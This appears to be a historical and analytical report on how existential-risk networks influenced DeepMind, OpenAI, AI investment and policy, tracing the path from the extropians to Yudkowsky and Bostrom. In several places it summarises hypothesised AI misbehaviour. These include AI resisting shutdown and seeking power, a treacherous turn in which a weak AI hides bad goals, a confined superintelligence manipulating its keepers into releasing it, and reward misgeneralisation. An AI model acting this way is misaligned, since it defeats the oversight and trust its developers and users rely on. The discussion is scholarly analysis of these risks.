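# The influence of existential-risk advocacy networks on the AI industry, investment and public policy

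## The communities, their beliefs and the meaning of influence

Since the 1990s, several overlapping communities have argued that artificial intelligence could end human life or radically change it. Their members helped to found, fund and staff leading AI companies. They also built a research field, advised governments and, by 2026, had paid for election campaigns. In this report, "existential-risk networks" means the charities, donors, researchers and company staff who make the danger from AI a priority. These networks have no common leadership and often disagree.

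An existential risk, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) also includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a civilisation that stops developing for good. The usual worry about AI is superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. In most accounts, artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, would come first.

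### The communities

Transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, is related to the fear of extinction. Bostrom defines "humanity" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and holds that permanently blocking a transformation of human biology could be an existential catastrophe. A transhumanist can therefore worry both about the dangers of superintelligence and about never developing it.

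Extropianism is a libertarian, optimistic form of transhumanism. Its followers organised around a journal from 1988, and later around a mailing list. They trusted free individuals and markets more than governments to deliver longer lives and better minds.

Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is coming and that people should work to bring it about safely. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) says the term "singularity" combines the ideas of accelerating progress, a break in history and superintelligence. It also reports critics' view that the idea is religious, a "rapture of the nerds". In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described people who expected a change comparable to the first appearance of life, perhaps 50 to 200 years away, many of whom had arranged to have their bodies or brains frozen at death in the hope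 of revival.

The rationalist community grew around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members want to reason better, and they worry about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Aaronson called a leading singularitarian, became the community's best-known writer.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. Much of its giving went to global health. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the case for AI risk, credits the singularity idea with helping to move donations from such causes towards preventing existential catastrophe. The careers charity 80,000 Hours makes the movement's own case in *The case for reducing existential risks*, arguing that human-caused threats are now far greater than natural ones.

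Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority today. Many effective altruists are longtermists, but an effective altruist who donates to buy malaria nets need not be one.

People often belong to several of these groups, and the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group them with others under the name TESCREAL. But their members disagree sharply about whether to build superintelligence soon. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, for people now alive, even a high risk of catastrophe may be worth taking. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who has long warned about AI, replied in *Full speed ahead* that this was accelerationism, the position that AI development should speed up with few restrictions, and called it "abhorrent".

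### The argument for extinction risk

AI could contribute to extinction without superintelligence, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) separates this route from the one that dominates the literature, in which AI systems pursue their own goals against human interests. The argument for the second route has four steps, and there is a serious objection to each.

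**Machines may exceed human ability.** Human brains are physical systems, and there is no obvious reason why evolution should have reached the upper limit of intelligence. AI already writes code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them, so the older objection that machines will come nowhere near human ability is now harder to defend. A better objection concerns measurement. The evaluation group METR publishes a widely used measure called the "time horizon", which tracks how long a task (in human working time) AI systems can complete. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that even an infinite horizon would prove only perfect reliability on a fairly narrow range of computer tasks. It would not test continual learning, creativity or learning from few examples. A rising time horizon is therefore not enough to establish that AI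 is approaching superintelligence. The objection is weaker against the premise itself, since a system need not beat people at everything to be dangerous.

**They may improve themselves.** The British mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities "could design even better machines" (Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Yudkowsky later framed the question as what returns a machine would get from using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent.

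Thorstad objects that good ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling transistor counts at a regular pace only by spending much more and hiring many more researchers, as research productivity fell eighteenfold.

A simple model shows what is at stake. Let A be the efficiency of AI systems and let its growth follow

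dA/dt = kA^r.

If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, so in practice the model must break down before then. In one common version, set out by Ord, r = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work in parallel and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With computing power fixed, an explosion then requires λ to exceed β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models improvements in capability as well as efficiency, also finds that returns must outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the sceptics' argument that researchers must test ideas in experiments that use a lot of computing power, so adding machine researchers helps little without more chips.

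Ord himself thinks the simple model makes an explosion look too easy, because each round of improvement takes time and that time cannot shrink to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up, settle at a fast but steady exponential and then level off. *Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis against recent philosophical critics, while *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, treats it as an open question whether gains compound over many generations. The objection is strong against a leap to godlike intelligence within weeks but weaker against the warning as a whole, since a much smaller acceleration could still outpace safety research and governments.

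**Capability does not guarantee good goals.** Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach (Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*). However, the thesis is about which minds are possible, and engineers do not choose among those at random. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things, so intelligence comes with values built in.

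For AI, it matters more that language models learn from human writing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asked GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and to say whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. That is evidence of moral understanding, but a machine can state a rule and still act on something else. Training has produced such gaps before. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe a game-playing system that researchers rewarded for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When the researchers moved the coin, the system still ran to the right. Thorstad answers that many such examples involve very simple systems.

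Some philosophers hope that a superintelligence would discover moral truth and follow it. Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), is not much reassured, because if the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, the machine might turn human bodies into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

Most goals give a machine reason to gain resources and resist shutdown, because resources usually help and a machine that is switched off cannot finish its task. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that catastrophe follows. Money would serve most people's goals too, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe works only if machines want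 power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would disempower humanity to get it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to justify the step mathematically in 2021. They proved that, under most ways of shuffling rewards among possible states, the best policy keeps options open and therefore tends to avoid shutdown, which their model represents as a single state with no exit. Thorstad replaces that state with a large closed network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep for ever. The same theorem then implies that most agents should enter the network, so the result depends heavily on how the modeller sets up the states.

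Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the claim, though one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The warnings are about that case, so Thorstad's objection limits this step of the argument but doesn't refute it. The whole argument also assumes that engineers will struggle to detect and correct bad goals before release, and Tarsney thinks it unclear whether they will.

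### The longtermist calculation

How much should one give up to lower such a risk? Longtermists answer with a multiplication. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. A reduction in risk of one millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^-8. The expected gain is

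10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

Bostrom's most conservative estimate is that there could be 10^16 future lives. On that estimate, lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by one in a hundred million counts for as much as saving a hundred million people. His estimate rises to 10^52 if it includes space settlement and minds that run on computers. The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a future life counts as much as a present one even if the person may never exist. Many people reject the second assumption.

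The method lets tiny probabilities dominate every choice. Bostrom writes that one might conclude that the smallest reduction in existential risk outweighs saving a billion lives for certain. But no data could confirm a 10^-8 change in risk, so supporters of almost any project could claim that it achieves one. Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, also object on political grounds that governments following the argument would impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule gains, which voters would not accept.

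They reply by dropping the astronomical numbers. If the risk is several per cent within decades, it threatens people already alive, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI (a 50% chance of human-level AGI times a 20% chance of disaster if it comes), 3% for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. An average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

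This is a much better argument for public policy, but it depends entirely on the percentages, which rest on judgements about the four steps above. Ord's views come from inside the networks. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median probability given for extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment was 5%, which suggests that the worry extends beyond the networks. But in an earlier survey, small changes in wording had shifted the answers implausibly.

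Counting only people alive today does not settle whether to slow down AI development. Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* assumes that superintelligence could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it at once would then lengthen the average life if the risk x of killing everyone were below about 97%, the point at which (1 − x) × 1,400 equals 40. If the technology added only twenty years, the limit would be about 33%. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, waiting is often better, usually for less than ten years. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said that he would not, all things considered, endorse the perspective of counting only people alive today.

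### Four channels and three tests of influence

Beliefs of this kind can reach companies and governments through four channels. *Ideas* are the concepts, arguments and forecasts that outsiders take up. *People* are the founders, employees, advisers and board members who carry those ideas into an institution. *Money* covers grants, investments and political donations. *Rules* are the laws, standards and company policies that advocates draft or press others to adopt. The channels reinforce one another. For example, a grant can pay for a fellowship, and the fellow may later help write a bill.

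A claim of influence has to pass three tests: the tie is documented in a grant record, a contract or a participant's own account; it came before the outcome; and the outcome probably would not have happened anyway. The third test concerns counterfactual influence, the difference a person or group made compared with what would have happened without them. It is by far the hardest because nobody can observe that alternative, but researchers can check whether other investors were ready to invest, or whether rivals without the tie behaved the same way. People can also have an influence they did not want, as when a warning about a technology persuades someone to build it.

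Swoboda and colleagues apply such reasoning to the charge that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings spread. They find no evidence that the warnings caused the rise and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would account for both the funding and the alarm. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the finding suits his employer. The finding also covers only one surge of investment. The warnings began well before ChatGPT and could have influenced particular founders and donors years earlier without noticeably changing total investment.

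## From transhumanism to fear of superintelligence, 1988–2005

The existential-risk networks grew out of a group that was eager for superintelligence. In the late summer of 1988, Max More, an English philosophy student in Los Angeles, and his friend Tom Morrow published fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*, their word for the opposite of entropy. It covered life extension, machine intelligence, space travel and "uploading", the transfer of a human mind to a computer. An email list followed in 1991 and a first conference in 1994, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several extropians, wrote about them as a sceptical friend.

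### The extropians

The movement was small. More ran the Extropy Institute from an upstairs room in his apartment. In March 1995 it had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed the list, the journalist Jim McClellan (1995) reported in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the Observer. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved online in 1997. Both figures may be right, since subscribers did not have to join the institute.

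The list mattered because of its participants, who included Goertzel, the teenage Yudkowsky, the future economist Robin Hanson and Bostrom, then a philosophy student. Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, who worked on digital money and are often suspected of having invented Bitcoin, also took part. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, and the public archives begin only in 1996, so nobody can say with much confidence who first persuaded whom. The archives include a racist email that Bostrom sent in 1996, which critics cite when they trace these movements to eugenics.

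More's principles called for perpetual progress, self-transformation, "practical optimism" and an open society. "No mysteries are sacrosanct, no limits unquestionable," he told McClellan. The extropians were radical libertarians. More wanted private owners for the oceans and the air because he thought they would make polluters pay, and he expected the benefits of new technology to trickle down from the rich to everyone else. Extropian doctrine explicitly excluded socialists from membership, and Goertzel found that most extropians wanted to abolish all or nearly all government.

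Transhumanists disagreed about what would become of ordinary people. Max More imagined a benevolent superhuman. The roboticist Hans Moravec, a hero of the movement, told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and that this did not much matter. Goertzel thought this contradiction was the creed's main weakness. So the possibility that machines would replace humanity was familiar on the list well before most of its members saw it as a reason for caution.

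### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre in March 1993. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four ways it could happen: computers might become intelligent, large networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain.

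Vinge argued that animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. A machine that ran such simulations much faster still would bring an equally large change, and nobody living before it could forecast what came next. Vinge called that point the Singularity. He built on I. J. Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines, but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

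Vinge saw no way to prevent this. He argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought confining the machine would also fail. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it could do a year of thinking in about half a minute of their time, and would soon find some "helpful advice" that led them to release it. He expected that building in strict rules would make a machine less capable than unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. He thought human extinction was one possible result, and was not sure it was the most frightening one.

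Vinge thought people could still influence how the change began. He suggested more work on combining people and computers, for instance in mixed chess teams, because improving an existing mind might be easier than building one from nothing.

The forecast depended heavily on hardware. Vinge admitted that if single neurons do far more computing than most experts believed, the machines of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress could stall. His claim about bans is weaker, because he asserted that competitors would always defect without considering whether they could inspect one another and enforce an agreement. Yet people who accepted that claim no longer had to ask whether to build superintelligence, only who should build it and how. They could therefore fear the technology and still think it responsible to develop it.

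### The plan to get there first

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky, aged 20, announced a strategy to the extropian list. His message, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), gave 2010 as the target date, and its signature included the words "Voting for Libertarians". In the plan itself, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he preferred 2005.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build a superintelligence because he thought it could prevent human extinction. He considered nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules, the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, through war, and believed a superintelligence could prevent that if it arrived first. He proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself repeatedly. Volunteers would write its core as open-source software. Companies would adopt it because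 it made programming cheaper, beginning with a tool for finding bugs, and would improve it further as they competed.

The plan also covered money and opinion. Yudkowsky wanted rich believers in Silicon Valley, sympathetic programmers, chief executives attracted to AI and "no interference from politicians". A charity would collect donations, and he hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually supply most of them. If governments tried to regulate AI, supporters should oppose or evade the rules, and if necessary the project could move to Australia or China. The strategy thus included ideas, people and money from the start, three of the channels through which these networks later gained influence, but treated rules only as an obstacle.

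Yudkowsky founded a charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins (Timelines, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In September 2000 the extropian Natasha Vita-More asked whether the institute meant to study the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky answered. "We're here to build the superintelligence." His funder, Atkins (2000), quotes the exchange in a reply, *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*.

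The sums were tiny. The Atkinses paid for a research fellowship of $24,000 a year and let Yudkowsky live rent-free on property they owned. In November 2002 they had to stop for financial reasons. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, told supporters that most big foundations were no use to him, partly because their committees feared looking foolish, and that a wealthy individual was the likeliest source. (Peter Thiel began matching donations three years later.)

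The Atkinses' support is the clearest case of influence through money before 2005. Both sides documented it, it preceded most of the institute's work, and Yudkowsky said that nobody could realistically do that work part-time. However, he had published his plan before the institute existed. The Atkinses' money gave him time to think and write, during which he concluded that the plan they were funding was a mistake.

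### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky explained the mistake in a series of blog posts in 2008. In 1997, he recalls in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. Suppose that life has a meaning with probability p, and that building the machine would then bring a gain of G. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth the same and nothing is gained or lost. The expected gain is

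p × G + (1 − p) × 0 = pG.

The possibility that life had no meaning did not affect the choice, so one could act as if it had one. Humans had failed to discover that meaning, but a superintelligence would find it and act on it, so G had to be positive. Anyone who objected that the machine might kill everybody was saying either that this would be the right thing to do or that nothing was right. If nothing was right, there could be no moral objection to building the machine.

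The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that "right" means whatever would compel any sufficiently intelligent mind to act. If nothing would compel every such mind, the machine has no reason to be good, and it still matters to people whether the machine kills them.

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, when he thought about his funder, Brian Atkins. He writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that Atkins would probably prefer not to die even if life were meaningless, and that it seemed wrong to take his money for a project that ignored this wish. Others with the same preference would have grounds to oppose the project. Yudkowsky therefore started to work out how programmers could give an AI a fallback morality in case it did not discover one for itself.

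In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term Friendly AI for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however far it advances beyond human ability. He argued that programmers could not rely on restraining such a system or keeping it ignorant, because those methods would fail as it grew more intelligent, so being friendly had to be the system's own goal.

Even with his new goal, Yudkowsky thought Friendly AI should be built as soon as possible after AI became feasible. He reasoned that faster computers make AI easier to build but do not make it easier to build safely. The longer the wait, the less an AI builder would need to understand, until a "good hacker" could do it. The same reasoning could support restricting computers, but he thought that was hopeless. He suggested that anyone who believed they could halt progress in computing should first get the world to give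 up nuclear weapons, as a test.

He also opposed regulation. He argued that a court could not verify that programmers had understood the problem, and that politicians would choose rules that sounded strict, such as unbreakable commands, over rules that worked. He warned that people who cannot accept any risk may reject a policy with a 20% risk of disaster in favor of one with a 5% chance of removing all risk and a 95% chance of leaving a 90% risk, which is an 85.5% risk overall. He invented these numbers, so the example shows only that a failed ban could be worse than no ban. Whether this was true of AI depended on how likely a ban was to fail and how safe his own project would be, and in 2001 he was overconfident about his project's safety.

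In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky says that his remaining confidence collapsed in 2002 while he was writing a science-fiction story involving a mindless physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome. He already knew that human intelligence and natural selection could produce improbable outcomes, and this third example helped him see what they had in common. He called each an optimization process, meaning something that pushes the future into a narrow range of possibilities. In a machine, one part would predict the results of each action and another would score them. Engineers could change the scoring without changing the prediction, which is close to what Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis.

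Yudkowsky applied the idea to his own 1997 design. He concluded that, as far as the design made sense, the machine would have exterminated humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run.

*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how, in 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan and kept the rest of his strategy, including the rush to start coding. In late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he decided to say that he was not ready to write code. This was embarrassing in a field that respected working programs, but he no longer believed that being more careful than one's rivals was enough, because even the best available project could kill everyone.

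Yudkowsky wrote this account six years or more after the events and admits that he is unsure of their order. One reader who remembered the period placed the change about a year earlier. The older documents still support his main point. The plan of 2000 relied on an AI that would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", and was almost entirely about reaching that point quickly. In 2003 the institute cancelled Flare, the programming language it had been developing for AI.

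Some people who took AI just as seriously as Yudkowsky criticized his new position. A commenter called Roko objected that minds need not have a single scoring function, and Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, thought researchers who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important problems and probably finish after someone else had built the first powerful system. Goertzel, who was the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010, complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he had never found a clear logical argument for the institute's central fear. Yudkowsky's insight, like the orthogonality thesis, was about which minds are possible, and he still needed an argument about which ones engineers would build.

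Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gave examples of how engineers might fail. An AI trained to make people smile could end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and one rewarded whenever a user pressed a button might fill it with ever larger records of its reward. The hard part was designing a goal that would not lead to such outcomes.

If engineers managed that, they would still have to choose the goal. Yudkowsky imagined a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not give him what he wants. Yudkowsky argued that an AI should likewise work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become better people, and act where those wishes agree. It should require much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent a disaster, and should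 shut down safely if it could not make sense of the wishes. Yudkowsky offered no method for working out these wishes, and he warned readers that debating the goal was a pleasant distraction from the technical problem.

### Bostrom's academic route

Yudkowsky worked outside the universities, while Bostrom brought related ideas into them. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which aimed to be more academic and politically broader than the extropians. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom introduced the definition of existential risk that the networks still use, and ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among eleven ways humanity might come to a sudden end. Yudkowsky had already quoted the ranking in *Creating Friendly AI*, so the paper must have circulated before publication.

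The definition made the subject easier to discuss in public because scholars could study AI alongside nuclear war without believing in cryonics or private ownership of air. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. This gave the study of such risks a base at a famous university, which the Singularity Institute could not offer academics or cautious donors.

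Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's projects were closely linked. According to Timelines, the Singularity Institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005. In 2005 Yudkowsky also wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited.

### Common ground in 2005

By then some transhumanists wanted superintelligence as fast as possible, and others wanted to solve the safety problem first. Both camps expected superintelligence, perhaps within their lifetimes, and thought it would end ageing and scarcity if it went well. The cautious camp had, if anything, more reason to care who built it.

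They also continued to distrust governments. As late as 2008, in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky largely accepted the technophiles' case against regulation, although he had also lost faith in scientists and private companies. He now demands a global ban, a form of what he dismissed in 2001 as "implausible to the point of impossibility".

Above all, both camps thought that a few exceptionally able people could decide the outcome by building the machine themselves. In February 2005 the Singularity Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, close to the programmers and millionaires Yudkowsky had hoped five years earlier to recruit. It still stated in its tax filings that its mission was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

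## Conferences, blogs and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, 2005–2015

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, was the rich Californian the Singularity Institute had hoped to find. He eventually gave more than $1 million, a large sum for such a small charity. He also paid for its conference, though he did not share its main worry. According to the journalist Hal Hodson in *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel told the 2009 audience that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to come, because the world needed new technology to escape economic decline.

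### The Summits and the blogs

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006. Its best-known speaker was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had published *The Singularity Is Near* the year before, but the organisers also invited sceptics such as the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Six more Summits followed, the last in 2012. The institute then sold the event to Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. The programmes stayed close to the extropians' interests. Talks in 2010 included "AI against Aging" and "Replacing Our Bodies". Researchers with unfashionable plans could meet potential funders at the Summits.

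Robin Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University, started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006 with support from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily for about two years. Most of his posts were about probability, self-deception and how to change one's mind, because he had come to think people would misjudge AI until they reasoned better. In 2009 his posts moved to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could publish their own essays and vote on one another's. Many of these readers decided that the best use of a well-trained mind was to work on AI, as Globaia puts it in a chart of these movements.

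In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how AI would arrive on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson expected many teams to trade and copy advances, so that none would get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought a single machine might improve itself so quickly that its goals would decide everyone's future, in which case it would matter enormously who built it first. DeepMind's founders took that possibility seriously, as did the people who set up OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind.

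### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, met Shane Legg at University College London. Legg was an early critic of the Singularity Institute's approach to safety. In 2010 they and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis since his schooldays, were looking for money to build AGI, an idea hardly any investors took seriously.

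*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) tells the story, drawing on more than thirty hours of interviews with Hassabis. Legg knew the singularitarians and took Hassabis to the Summit in San Francisco that August. According to a summary of the book in the Millicosm *Book Review*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction to Thiel.

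Hodson calls Hassabis's talk at the Summit an alibi for getting a minute with Thiel. Hassabis told the audience that attempts to write down all the rules of thought had failed, and that copying the brain's wiring was like trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors. He wanted to study the brain's methods, such as learning by replaying experiences during sleep, and reproduce them in software.

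At a party in Thiel's house, Hassabis talked about chess instead. He had prepared for a year, and he discussed the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel asked the founders back the next day. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) quotes Hassabis as saying that Thiel decided within the first meeting, although he had never invested outside the United States. Thiel and his venture capital firm put in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), which was 70% of the £2 million DeepMind raised in all.

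Some accounts list Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who became one of the main donors to work on existential risk, among DeepMind's first investors. Tallinn has corrected them, saying that he took no part in the first round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

### Musk, Google and the safety conditions

About two years after Thiel's investment, Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference that Thiel's fund had organised. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars partly as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed the settlers and destroyed them there too. Musk had not thought of that. The warning soon led him to buy a small stake in DeepMind to be closer to the technology, despite his rule against investing in companies he did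 not run.

That autumn, Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network, a program that learns from examples through layers of simple connected units, could recognise objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Baidu offered them $12 million to join the company. They instead held an auction among Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Hinton's group stopped the bidding at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google.

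Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best protection against misuse. Metz and colleagues say the auction persuaded him that he had to sell, but Hodson reports that Hassabis still had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by making games. These accounts can both be true, since cash that covered 2013 might not have covered a salary war with Google. Hassabis could also no longer turn to Thiel, who by late 2012 considered further investment too expensive and AI too mainstream, according to the LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history.

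Musk may have prompted Google's interest in DeepMind by boasting about his stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Facebook offered the founders more money, but Mark Zuckerberg would not accept their safety conditions, and Hassabis also doubted that Zuckerberg saw AI as more important than virtual reality. Musk made a late, unsuccessful bid. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million or $650 million, depending on the report.

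The founders set two conditions, that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Hodson describes a contract behind the second condition, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of the core AGI technology if it ever existed. One of his sources said the contract had real legal force. Another said all three founders sat on the board, which would make it less independent than claimed.

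Concern about AGI affected the terms of a very large sale, but those terms did not last. The Millicosm review notes that by 2026 the oversight committee no longer existed and Google was selling military technology to the government. The agreement protected AGI, which did not yet exist, from Google, which meanwhile paid for the staff and computers.

### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico meeting

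Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014, six months after Google bought DeepMind. He argued that the first project to build a superintelligent system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a clever machine with bad goals would behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong, so testing might not reveal those goals in time.

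He also set out a simple model of a race, in which each team's performance is its capability minus what it gives up for safety precautions, and the best performer builds the first superintelligence. If all teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so each has a reason to take fewer than the others until no team takes any. A team with a large lead can take precautions and still win. The model is crude because it leaves out the caution of people who expect to die in a disaster. Still, it is an argument against founding a second AGI company to compete with the first.

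The book became a bestseller. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, praised it on his blog in February 2015 and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The philosopher John Searle objected in the *New York Review of Books* that computers only manipulate symbols and have no desires, so they cannot want to harm anyone. This does not answer Bostrom's argument, which concerns what a machine does, since a chess program can win without any desire to win. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, made the more practical objection that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This was a reasonable view of priorities in 2015, when nobody knew how to build such a system.

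The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The institute wanted AI researchers to hear the argument from colleagues. In January 2015 it held a private meeting in Puerto Rico for scientists from universities and companies, including DeepMind, and for people who had written about the danger for years. Participants then published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter did not mention extinction, which made it easier for mainstream scientists to sign.

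Elon Musk attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and days later he gave the institute $10 million for research grants. It was the largest donation anyone had made to AI safety. That December, he and other backers pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, a new laboratory that would build AI.

### "Someone other than Google"

Much of the founders' correspondence is public because Musk later sued OpenAI. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) values the case at $150 billion. OpenAI (2024) had already released a selection of emails to rebut him. Both sides had reasons to be selective about what they published, but the founders were not writing for a jury in 2015.

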